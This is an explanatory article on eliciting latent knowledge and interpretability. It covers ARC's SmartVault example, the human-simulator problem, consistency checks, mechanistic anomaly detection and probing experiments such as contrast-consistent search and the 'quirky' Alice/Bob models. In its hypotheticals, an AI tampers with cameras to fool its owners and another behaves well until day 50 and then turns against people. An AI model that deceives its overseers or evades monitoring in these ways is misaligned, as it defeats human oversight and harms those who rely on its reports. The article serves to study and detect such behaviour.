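# Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as a goal for interpretability research

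## What does eliciting latent knowledge ask of interpretability?

Interpretability research tries to understand an AI model by examining its internal computation. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they come without labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to work out what those steps are and which intermediate quantities they produce.

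Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is how to get a model to report its latent knowledge honestly, even where nobody can check the answer. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to do its task but does not necessarily state in its output. In a talk abstract that Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave the example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. The model may infer where objects are and how fast they move, but it outputs only the frame.

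In ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the problem over about a hundred pages, mostly discussing ways to train a model to answer questions. They cover interpretability in roughly one page of an appendix, and that page makes little sense without the example used throughout the rest of the report.

### The SmartVault

The example is a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and actuators and has a diamond inside. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot work the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is the predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next from what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video the second model rates highly.

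Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge only the video. A plan that keeps the diamond safe may produce the same video as a plan that lets a thief steal it. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the camera lens. The search was for plans that people would rate highly, and this is one of them, so the thief hasn't outwitted the AI.

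Christiano and colleagues favour adding independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, partly because a capable enough system might defeat those too, and partly because it seems a bad position to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it. They start instead from the predictor's accuracy about the video. If it correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond *because* someone has tampered with the camera, then its computation must reflect the tampering somewhere. An owner who could get at that information would only need to ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and could reject the plan if the answer was "no", even without understanding how the theft would have worked.

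### Two reporters with the same score

The reporter is the component that answers such questions. In the simplest design, it is a second output, or "head", attached to the predictor, so it can use everything the predictor has computed. The simplest way to train it is on questions about scenarios in which people are sure what happened, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly about scenarios people cannot follow.

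To show how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the values of some variables, one can use the net to compute how likely the possible values of the others are. The two nets can have different variables. The predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

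Training could produce a reporter called the direct translator, which finds the diamond's location in the predictor's variables and answers with whichever of the human's options matches that location. It could also produce a human simulator, which takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude. The human simulator does not use the variables that record where the diamond is.

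| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture undetectably | A diamond | No | Yes |

Only scenarios like those in the top two rows can supply reliable training data, and the reporters give the same answers on them. The reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and nothing in the data favours the honest one. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and has a lower loss than the direct translator. A vault that relies on a human simulator once again rewards plans that fool people.

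The same problem arises outside the vault example. Astral Codex Ten describes it in a language model trained on answers that people have marked right or wrong, where "tell the truth" and "say what the questioner believes is the truth" both fit the marks. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which is about training language models under varying quality of oversight, still explains its approach in terms of the direct translator and the human simulator.

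### When the concepts don't match

Could better data separate the two? Christiano and colleagues try several ways. A person could operate the vault, invent tricks that fool other people, and label the results from inside knowledge. That penalises a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker, but one that imitates an onlooker who thinks of every trick a human operator might try would still pass. AI assistants could teach people more about the world, which moves the same problem up a level. It may also cost too much, since a solution is supposed to need only a little more computation than the original training did, and explaining a discovery to people can be harder than making it. (They compare predicting how a protein folds with explaining why it folds that way.)

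If people adopted whichever Bayes net predicts best, they might find nothing in it that they recognise as a diamond or a robber. This is ontology mismatch, where the model represents the world in concepts very different from human ones. In *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement of the work, the Alignment Research Center named the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

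A simple example of a mismatch between a model's concepts and human ones is a predictor that represents the world as atoms, while people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but unlikely. They worry more about messy mismatches, where the model's internal quantities aren't finer or coarser versions of human concepts, or anything a person would call a concept. They point to large language models, in which researchers could recognise some structures but little else. They are unsure, though, and grant that such models may mostly use human concepts.

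The most natural way to favour the direct translator is to penalise complexity, since looking up an answer ought to be simpler than simulating a person's reasoning. A mismatch between the predictor's concepts and people's undermines this approach, because the lookup gets longer as the concepts get further apart. One worked example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many live neighbours they have. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only counts of live cells over large blocks and think in terms of objects, such as one they call D, which covers five cells and moves diagonally.

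To answer where a particular D will be in four steps, the direct translator needs the exact cell pattern of every kind of object, so that it can add up the probability the predictor gives to histories with that pattern in that place. The human simulator needs the counts, plus people's rules of thumb about how objects behave. As objects are made of more cells, the stored patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules of thumb grow more slowly. At some size, the human simulator therefore becomes the simpler program and the penalty selects it. They consider penalising computing time a little more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but this also fails if simulating the human takes little enough computation.

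"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a possible predictor for which the strategy would yield a bad reporter. A single coherent counterexample defeats the strategy, however improbable it is, because the goal is a worst-case solution, meaning a method that works however training shapes the model internally. It is fair to object that no real predictor is a Bayes net or a perfect model of a cellular automaton, but under these rules that objection doesn't save a strategy that fails on one.

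Their main reason is that a method that depends on people keeping up with the AI may stop working soon after the AI overtakes them, with little warning and little time to invent another. They also suspect that the worst case might be easier to work on, since one can test ideas on paper in simple imaginary worlds. None of the strategies in the main text survived the game. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

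### What would count as a solution

The exact statement of the goal is in another appendix. It starts from an ordinary model, with some architecture and some loss that training minimises. A solution supplies a modified architecture that does the same job but can also answer a question *Q* in natural language, and a way of training it with a similar amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues then require three things of the result:

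1. It runs in similar time to the original model.
2. When nobody asks it a question, it does the original task about as well.
3. When someone does ask, it never gives an answer *A* that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer *A′*.

The conditions on speed and performance keep the method competitive. Without them one could "solve" the problem by building a feebler predictor that people understand, and somebody else would build the stronger one anyway. The quotation marks around "knows" are theirs. They have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one before the problem is solved. (Whether a network can know anything at all is a further dispute.) In place of a definition they give a set of signs which, all present together, would strongly suggest that the model knew better. Say it answered "the diamond is there" when the diamond was gone:

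- The question is plainly about something in the outside world, here the whereabouts of the diamond.
- The two answers are very different.
- The whereabouts of the diamond have observable effects, and people roughly understand those effects.
- The model understands how people use the words, and would answer correctly in cases where people can tell, if that lowered its loss.
- The whereabouts of the diamond matter to the model's own task, so that the best output would be different if the diamond were elsewhere.
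- Some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the whereabouts of the diamond, and this correlation is what causes the lower loss.
- On this particular input, the model's output scores much better in the real world, where the diamond is gone, than it would if the diamond were there, and it does so because of that same feature.

Someone could argue for most of these signs from behaviour alone, but those that mention a feature of the computation set a higher bar for claims to have found knowledge inside a network. The predictor must have a pattern of activations that correlates with the diamond's location, and must use that pattern on the input in question. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say how to test the signs in an arbitrary case and that they ultimately rely on human judgment. They defend this by pointing out that the proposals so far fail in cases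 where the answer is clear. They would count it as significant progress if a proposal were good enough for people to argue over whether the AI "really knew".

They restrict themselves to "narrow" elicitation for the same reason. They want right answers to questions that already mean something to the person asking, in cases where anyone who understood the situation would agree on the answer. The Alignment Research Center later described the goal of ELK, roughly, as getting honest answers to "straightforward" questions whose answers the model knows.

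Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and a person asks it whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If it is, the AI should say yes, even though nothing in its own representation stays the same. If someone has swapped the chair for a look-alike, "it's the same chair" is wrong, even if the swap relied on physics the person has never heard of. But under the standard in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", an odd answer to people who think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, wouldn't count against a method. The miasma theory is too vague for there to be a clearly correct answer.

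So a method could pass while leaving much unexplained. Christiano and colleagues think this might still be enough for safety. They argue that an AI that keeps people alive and well and gives them room to think can let them settle hard questions about what they want later, and that if it is unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover some kinds of manipulation. For example, if someone saw an advertisement designed to change their values five years later, every straightforward question would still have a reassuring answer. They sketch a separate approach to such manipulation, which they call a best guess.

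An interpretability researcher could pass this test by reliably extracting a few mundane facts from a network, without fully explaining how it works. But the method would also have to be reliable on networks that nobody has built yet, with internals that may look nothing like today's.

### The page on interpretability

The appendix section "Mechanistic interpretability" begins with the hope that, if researchers understood how a network arrives at its outputs, they could "read off" what it knows instead of training it to tell them. In the easiest case, a single neuron in the network represents whether there is a diamond in the room, and a researcher just looks at that neuron.

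Christiano and colleagues note that fine-tuning (here, further training on labelled questions) would work equally well in this case. A reporter penalized for using more than a few neurons would probably settle on the same neuron. Even here, the neuron might instead represent whether a *human would think* there is a diamond. They suggest that its relationships to other neurons could rule this out. For example, it would be suspicious if the neuron depended on the picture the camera was about to show and ignored the contents of the room.

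Ontology mismatch produces the hard cases. In these cases, the familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, and at worst the recipe for finding it is more complex than the predictor itself. A recipe that complex could do its own computation: take the predicted video, simulate a person's reasoning about it, and output something that behaves just as a researcher expects a "diamond" variable to behave. In their words, the reporter can "make up" the structure that people are looking for. The researcher would then have mistaken a human simulator for a discovery about the network.

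They reduce this to two questions: how complex interpretations will need to become, and how researchers or their tools decide which ones are correct.

Later work has made the worry about invented structure much more precise. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a popular way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher picks an algorithm and fits an "alignment map", a function that converts the network's activations into new variables, some of which correspond to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then replaces the value of one of these corresponding variables with its value on a different input, converts back to activations, runs the rest of the network, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The share of correct results is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

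If the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can provably be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task and that no layer loses information about the input.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem to include networks that can't do the task. One task was to complete sentences in which two people appear and one of them then gives something to the other; the right completion is the recipient's name. The algorithm under test checks the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm to language models with random weights with 100% accuracy. When they allowed only linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the activations, the match came close to perfect only for a fully trained model. The meaningful result therefore depended on a restriction the researchers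 imposed, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't specify which restriction is right.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would carry over to new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map as a form of extreme overfitting, so it would not be safe to conclude from the theorem that every interpretation is empty. The experiments are harder to dismiss, because they measured accuracy on examples held out from training.

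The evidence on complexity so far is milder than the worst case. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), as of August 2025 nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable in a non-linear form. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do store variables non-linearly, in what researchers call "onion" representations. It is unclear how reassuring the lack of examples in language models is, since most researchers search with linear maps and would tend to miss non-linear forms.

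Christiano and colleagues expect people to decide which interpretations are correct by checking that interpretations of different parts of the network are consistent, and by judging which interpretation is less likely to have built the concept from scratch. Elsewhere they compare the task to receiving the source code of our universe from the aliens who run it. The true correspondence between the code and everyday life might "click into place" once someone found it. They aren't satisfied with that, and want to be able to say how people would recognise the correspondence for any model.

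This is why they call interpretability and fine-tuning approaches to ELK "extremely closely related". Researchers who look inside the network still have to specify what makes an answer right. Judging one interpretation to be less contrived than another works as a regulariser, a penalty that steers training towards some solutions over others. If someone could write down all the checks and penalties, the result could serve as a loss function for training a reporter or as a recipe for automated interpretability, and either would be a plausible solution to ELK. Otherwise, both approaches rely on ad hoc methods that may not carry over to more powerful models.

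Christiano and colleagues pose a problem for alignment and describe what an interpretability method would have to do to solve it, but they don't say that all interpretability research should aim at that. In a footnote, they grant that other researchers care about different questions, such as what kinds of interpretation existing models need and how to search for explanations of what networks do. They also list mechanistic interpretability among the things that might make ELK easy in practice, in a world where severe ontology mismatch never comes up. They consider the difference in method more important. Interpretability researchers typically study how present-day networks hold knowledge and try to scale that understanding up as models improve, while ARC wanted a method that would recover the knowledge no matter how the predictor worked.

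## How did Christiano and Xu explain the goal on AXRP, and where did ARC take it?

In December 2021, the month the ELK report came out, Christiano discussed the purpose of interpretability on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about research on AI risk. Asked which of other people's research looked promising, Christiano named interpretability first, describing it as a building block that keeps turning up in plans for alignment. But Christiano thought most existing methods were close to studying behaviour from outside. Researchers change part of the input, see the answer go wrong, and conclude that the network was relying on that part.

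Christiano explained his own reason for wanting something better by imagining an AI that chooses its actions by the video they will lead to. The future it brings about is terrible, except for a nice village in front of the camera. The AI built the houses, and it makes sure the camera never turns away from them. Very few courses of action produce exactly that video, so an AI that deliberately picks one must understand a good deal about what lies outside the frame. Christiano thought finding the gap between what is happening and what people see was a modest thing to ask of interpretability tools, and he knew of few other credible ways to find it. He added that there are many other stories about how interpretability could help.

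Detecting the gap is easier than answering questions, which ELK's reporter has to do. But the AI in the story is also assumed to be trying to deceive. In the SmartVault example, a search finds a plan that looks good on video, and there may be no deceptive intention for a tool to detect.

### Keeping the knowledge and discarding the aim

In his own research at the time, Christiano tried to separate what a model knows from what it is trying to do. Training may produce useful knowledge of the world together with a goal that nobody wanted. His toy example was a system that holds statements about the world and applies rules to derive new ones. Its last step is to look for an action that, according to those statements, leads to someone pressing its reward button. One could remove that step and train the system to report its statements in ordinary language instead. People would then look for actions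 whose reported results they like. They could also supervise the reporting at each step, since someone who has seen the statements after *n* − 1 steps can judge the *n*th fairly well.

This works well because the toy system already represents the world as statements. A model that represents the world as atoms can search for the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, but it has no direct way to search for one that leaves the people in it happy. It can still predict what people will say on camera. If you train it to talk about cats, its output may track when a person would say there is a cat, which makes it a human simulator.

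On the podcast, Christiano discussed several training objectives that might favour an honest translation instead. Human labels don't separate it from the alternative, and penalties for slow or complicated translations weren't good enough. He next considered checking answers against each other, since people may know that A and B can't both be true even when they can't label either one. Christiano said this wasn't good enough either.

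### A consistency check, worked through

Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example of such a check. A robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault intervenes. Over some range of situations, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

The example then adds a clue, X, which is that the vault keeps accessing the same location in memory. The predictor accounts for the fact that this can corrupt nearby memory and so help to take over the camera. Given X, it puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance that the diamond will look safe at about 50%. A person can notice X but doesn't see what it means, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1% and the chance that the diamond will look safe at 2%.

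The human simulator combines these two views. It takes from the predictor the 50% chance that the video will show a diamond, then works out what a person would conclude from such a video. The person thought tampering and a successful defence were equally likely beforehand, so on seeing a diamond they would give each a 50% chance, which makes the overall probability of each 25%. They would almost never conclude that both happened, because either one is enough to explain the video. The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities.

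| Given clue X | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Diamond safe | 25% | 1% |
| Both | 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | about 6% | about 0.5% |

(The simulator's 0.5% is the printed figure. The method used for the rest of its column gives about 0.25%, which makes the gap slightly wider.)

The simulator's answers imply that tampering and a safe diamond occur together far less often than they would by chance. One can detect this without knowing the truth in any single case, by running the reporter on many inputs that have X and tallying its answers, and then penalise the reporter for the suspicious correlation. Honest answers could also be negatively correlated, since a real vault might have the resources only to tamper or to keep the diamond safe, not both. But wherever people underestimate how often the diamond will look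 safe, the simulator's correlation is more negative than the honest one.

A bad reporter can fake this consistency. It starts from the simulator's answers and looks for pairs of properties whose correlation would expose it. It then shifts its answers in the opposite direction, without changing those about anything people can observe. It could even overshoot and look more consistent than the direct translator.

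The remaining hope is that cheating takes too much computation. To determine which way to shift, the reporter has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, and the obvious way to do that is to run the enormous predictor many times. However, a much smaller model might be enough. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human's model of the world, a model only twice the human's size could find many human errors with negligible extra computation, and a penalty on computing time would still favour the cheating reporter. Christiano and colleagues say their general argument against consistency checks is far from conclusive, and they think some check might still give honest reporters a large advantage.

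Their favourite approach was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. On AXRP, Christiano gave the example that when there is a bark, there is probably a dog, and a reporter's answers should reflect that. If they do so because a single weight in the predictor connects the two, the explanation is very simple and is about the predictor. The human simulator's answers are consistent because it searches for a story a person would find coherent. An objective that rewarded the first kind of explanation might be hard to cheat, because a reporter that cheated cleverly would be consistent only because it reasoned about the checks. But the ELK report had no good definition of a "reason", and Christiano said that none of the objectives tried so far quite worked.

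### From translation to anomaly detection

By July 2023, when Mark Xu explained ARC's work to Filan, the idea had become mechanistic anomaly detection. Xu gave the example of a factory that makes widgets. Its owner doesn't know what every bad widget looks like but knows that the average one is fine, so the factory measures them all and sets aside the outliers. ARC wanted to do the same with a model's reasoning by collecting data on which the model behaves well, working out the mechanisms that produce this behaviour, and flagging any new output produced by a different mechanism.

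Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this to the diamond example. Ordinarily, the picture of the diamond stays the same from frame to frame because light is reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The usual explanation no longer applies, and one can notice this without translating the predictor's concepts into "diamond" and "fake". This avoids much of the translation problem, but it requires trusted data in which the diamond really was there, and an explanation of the network's behaviour good enough to fail when the picture stays the same for a different reason.

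Xu hoped the method would also catch an AI that behaves well only until it can get away with something worse. For example, an AI might check the date every day and plan to turn against people on day 50. If its training stopped on day 40, it would look harmless. But any explanation of why it was harmless would have to include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always came out true. On day 50 the check would come out false, so the explanation would no longer hold, and the method would flag this before anyone knew what the AI was about to do.

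However, a model trained in 2023 has also never seen the date 2024, so harmless inputs can look new too. Xu argued that if the world isn't changing much, a million good examples from the same source as the new inputs should already include any mechanism much more common than one in a million. If everything new is treated as suspicious, false alarms should then occur at a rate of about one in a million. People can inspect each alarm, add the harmless mechanisms to the approved list, and gather more data if there are still too many alarms.

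This bound works for any single mechanism but is less reliable for the total. If many harmless mechanisms are each that rare, a new one will still turn up quite often. Filan made a similar point with the example of an AI journalist covering the brief mutiny in Russia that summer. Even after a million ordinary days, the mutiny would be new to the AI, so the detector would have to either raise a false alarm or let new behaviour through.

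Xu replied that the journalist could report an unfamiliar event in a familiar way, much as a model that has learned to add can use the same algorithm on larger numbers. Filan objected that an AI running the Russian army would have to think about problems it had never considered. One could describe its reasoning so generally that it still counted as the same, but then "play nice until you can take over" would count as the same reasoning too. Xu called this an extremely valid objection and restated it using the example of an AI deflecting a meteor. People would want the AI to do something wildly new to deflect the meteor, but not to use the distraction to start a rebellion.

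### "For the normal reason"

Xu's fuller reply was to monitor less of the system, checking only that the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, which is that it's in the vault. The diamond can be in the vault for any reason, including a plan nobody has seen before.

Suppose a camera and a scale each report a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would report one 25% of the time, but they do so 50% of the time because a real diamond sets off both. Occasionally one of them misfires, but both misfire at once so rarely that an explanation can leave this case out and still account for, say, 99.9% of the variation in the training data.

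The AI now has five levers, each costing a dollar to flip. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the camera report a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the scale. The cheapest plan that satisfies both sensors is to flip the fourth and fifth. To test a plan, one looks for an explanation that covers the training data and accounts for each sensor's reading on its own, but doesn't imply that both report a diamond together. Such an explanation exists for the two-lever plan, because it can leave out the possibility of both sensors misfiring at once, so the alarm goes off. The wall passes the test, even though the AI has never built one before. Its readings come from a real diamond, and any adequate explanation of the training data must already include the fact that a real diamond makes both sensors report one.

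I find this the most convincing part of the proposal as a description of what we would want, but it depends heavily on how finely we divide up mechanisms.

 

Filan pointed out that "the AI wanted it to look as if there was a diamond" is a single cause that explains both readings. Xu answered that an explanation would have to describe how the AI affected each sensor, but admitted to being confused about this area.

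This requires a definition of an explanation. ARC's candidate was the heuristic argument, which Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu had introduced in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. It starts with a rough guess that treats quantities as unrelated, so that the average of A × B is the average of A times the average of B. A heuristic argument lists the places where that guess is wrong. If it includes a correlation between A and B, adding their covariance (a measure of how far they vary together) gives the right answer. For a network, one makes the guess by calculating averages layer by layer, and the argument supplies the correlations needed to explain what the network does. Xu thought of such an argument as something like a set of mechanisms. A new input then counts as an anomaly if some argument explains 99.9% of the variation in training but fails on that input.

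Xu told Filan that the field of interpretability would have done a good job even if it achieved only anomaly detection on powerful models. Xu also thought the most likely outcome of ARC's own attempt was that "we just get nothing".

### What became of the programme

At the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving the problem or understand much better what makes it difficult. Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within the year that changed the whole picture. After much of 2022, ARC had a new approach but had not yet defined its central notion. In its anomaly-detection post, ARC conceded that there was a good chance that finding the necessary explanations would be impossible.

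Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raises the worry that even a full set of explanations might not be enough. Fermat's primality test offers an analogy. To test a number *n*, one picks a number *a* that shares no factor with it and checks whether *a* to the power *n* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but some numbers that aren't prime, such as 561, also pass for every such *a*. A number can therefore pass for two quite different reasons, and understanding both doesn't automatically provide a quick way to tell which one applies. Mathematicians eventually found fast tests that distinguish the two. There may be no such test for two mechanisms inside a neural network, so one could understand the network in general and still not know whether this particular diamond is real.

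David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, came away sceptical of ARC's agenda. In the series of posts *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi argues that one basic problem is that it is always somewhat unclear what counts as explaining a model's behaviour well enough. Matolcsi's post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* presents anomaly detection as one of two tasks that ARC chose to pin this down; the other is estimating the probability of very rare outputs. ARC's post *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends the series to anyone who wants to understand the objections.

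By then ARC was moving towards a more easily tested goal. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, credit most of that year's progress to the narrower aim of beating random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Researchers ordinarily find out how often a model does something by running it on many inputs and counting. A catastrophe that happens once in a billion inputs will probably not show up in a million of them. ARC wants to estimate such quantities from the network's weights instead, and conjectures that a "mechanistic" estimate can always do at least as well as sampling. The summary of an ARC talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that this conjecture could supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

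In a first result, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network without running it. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling. It carries averages, correlations and more complicated statistics through the layers, an approach that comes directly from heuristic arguments. But these networks have random weights and haven't been trained. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, which has to deal with training, to be much harder.

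This is quite different from asking a model whether the diamond is there. In Neyman and colleagues' starting scheme, a separate detector decides which outputs are catastrophic, and the model is trained to set it off as rarely as possible. If the detector relies on the camera, it will miss the thief, and accurately estimating how often it goes off won't help. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from June 2026, Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher Michael Winer treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem. It belongs to a part of the agenda that ARC has recently spent very little time on. Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner", and writes that it would cure deception if it worked, but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical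 conjecture.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and still expects explanations to help define training objectives in terms of what *causes* a regularity, such as the diamond's steady appearance on camera. ARC hasn't developed that idea much lately, because finding explanations at all looks like the bottleneck. According to Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), the plan rests on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so a training process could search for both. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not, and gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the bets are wrong, Christiano sees a significant probability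 that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

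## How well can interpretability tools report what a model knows?

To test whether a tool can report what a model knows, researchers need a model that has been shown to know the answer and has some reason not to give it. A wrong report doesn't count against the tool if the model doesn't know the answer, and a correct report adds nothing if the model would have answered honestly anyway. The tool should be trained only on cases that the human labellers can judge and scored on cases where they would be wrong, because a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers in all other cases. Researchers should also compare the tool with a black-box baseline, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, such as clever prompting. If the baseline does just as well, there was no need to look inside the model.

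These requirements conflict. To score a tool on cases where people would be wrong, the experimenter has to know the right answer. Experimenters therefore plant the answer or withhold labels they already have. None of the experiments below tests the hard case, where the model knows something no human can check, though some come closer than others.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features of a network share, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It runs both versions through the model and records the activations.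 The most obvious difference between the versions is the last word, so the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from one and the average "No" activation from the other. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property from activations, then gives each version a probability of being true. If these are *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", training minimises the average over all questions of

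(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalises the smaller of the two probabilities, which favours confident answers. Assigning 0.5 to both statements gives a loss of 0.25, while assigning 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.01. The formula doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups is "true", and Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

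Burns and colleagues tested a probe trained without labels on five models and ten datasets. On average it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted to remove any bias towards one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, to prompt the models to continue the pattern. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. An ELK method should stay accurate in this way when a model's answers get worse, but the wrong answers hardly affected most of the other models. The questions were also easy for people, such as whether a film review is positive.

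The loss is much less specific to truth than Burns and colleagues had hoped. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version when the question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse otherwise. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

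The proof leaves open whether training would ever find such a probe, so experiments tested this. In one, the language model Chinchilla read film reviews, and each prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies. The prompt then gave Alice's opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. The probe learned to predict Alice's opinion and failed to predict whether the review was positive. The activations also grouped reviews by their real sentiment, but this grouping was weaker, and the probe picked up the more prominent one.

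The prompt is rather contrived, and Alice had to repeat herself emphatically to get a similarly clear result with a model trained to follow instructions. Still, a probe that reports what a character believes is worryingly close to a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods of this kind to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from its simulation of someone else's.

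### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), from the AI research group EleutherAI, describes a test with most of the features of a fair one. The researchers trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. For example, when the name is Bob, a model asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere answers according to whether the city is east of Greenwich.

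They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is always the same as what the model is about to say, so a probe could learn to track either one. In the middle layers, probes mostly learned the correct answer and kept reporting it even when the model was about to give Bob's answer. In later layers, they sometimes followed the model's output instead.

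Mallen and colleagues scored probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. They then worked out how much of the gap between an untruthful probe and a truthful one each method recovered:

(method's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is a probe trained to give the correct answers on Alice's prompts. The best method, trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

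That method was ordinary logistic regression with labels, applied to pairs of "Yes" and "No" versions. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54%, but the figure dropped to 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, including those nobody can label. Being able to learn from such questions is its supposed advantage.

Retraining all the weights, instead of altering the models lightly, made the correct answers only slightly harder to recover. Averaged over methods, the share recovered fell from 56% to 53%. A more serious concern is that the floor and the ceiling are both probes, so neither is a black-box baseline. Anyone who knew how these models worked could get better answers than the best probe gave by changing "Bob" to "Alice".

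The hard questions are also hard only in a limited sense, because they involve less populous cities or larger numbers, and a person can look up or calculate the answers. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on questions that defeat human experts aren't practical, because there would be no known answers to check against. Their results are good evidence that a probe can extrapolate from easier questions to harder ones within a familiar kind of task, but not that it can extrapolate to concepts people don't have.

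### Flagging Bob's answers

Mallen and colleagues used the same models to test mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's proposal to flag outputs that a model produces by an unfamiliar internal mechanism. They trained a detector only on Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of about 0.95.

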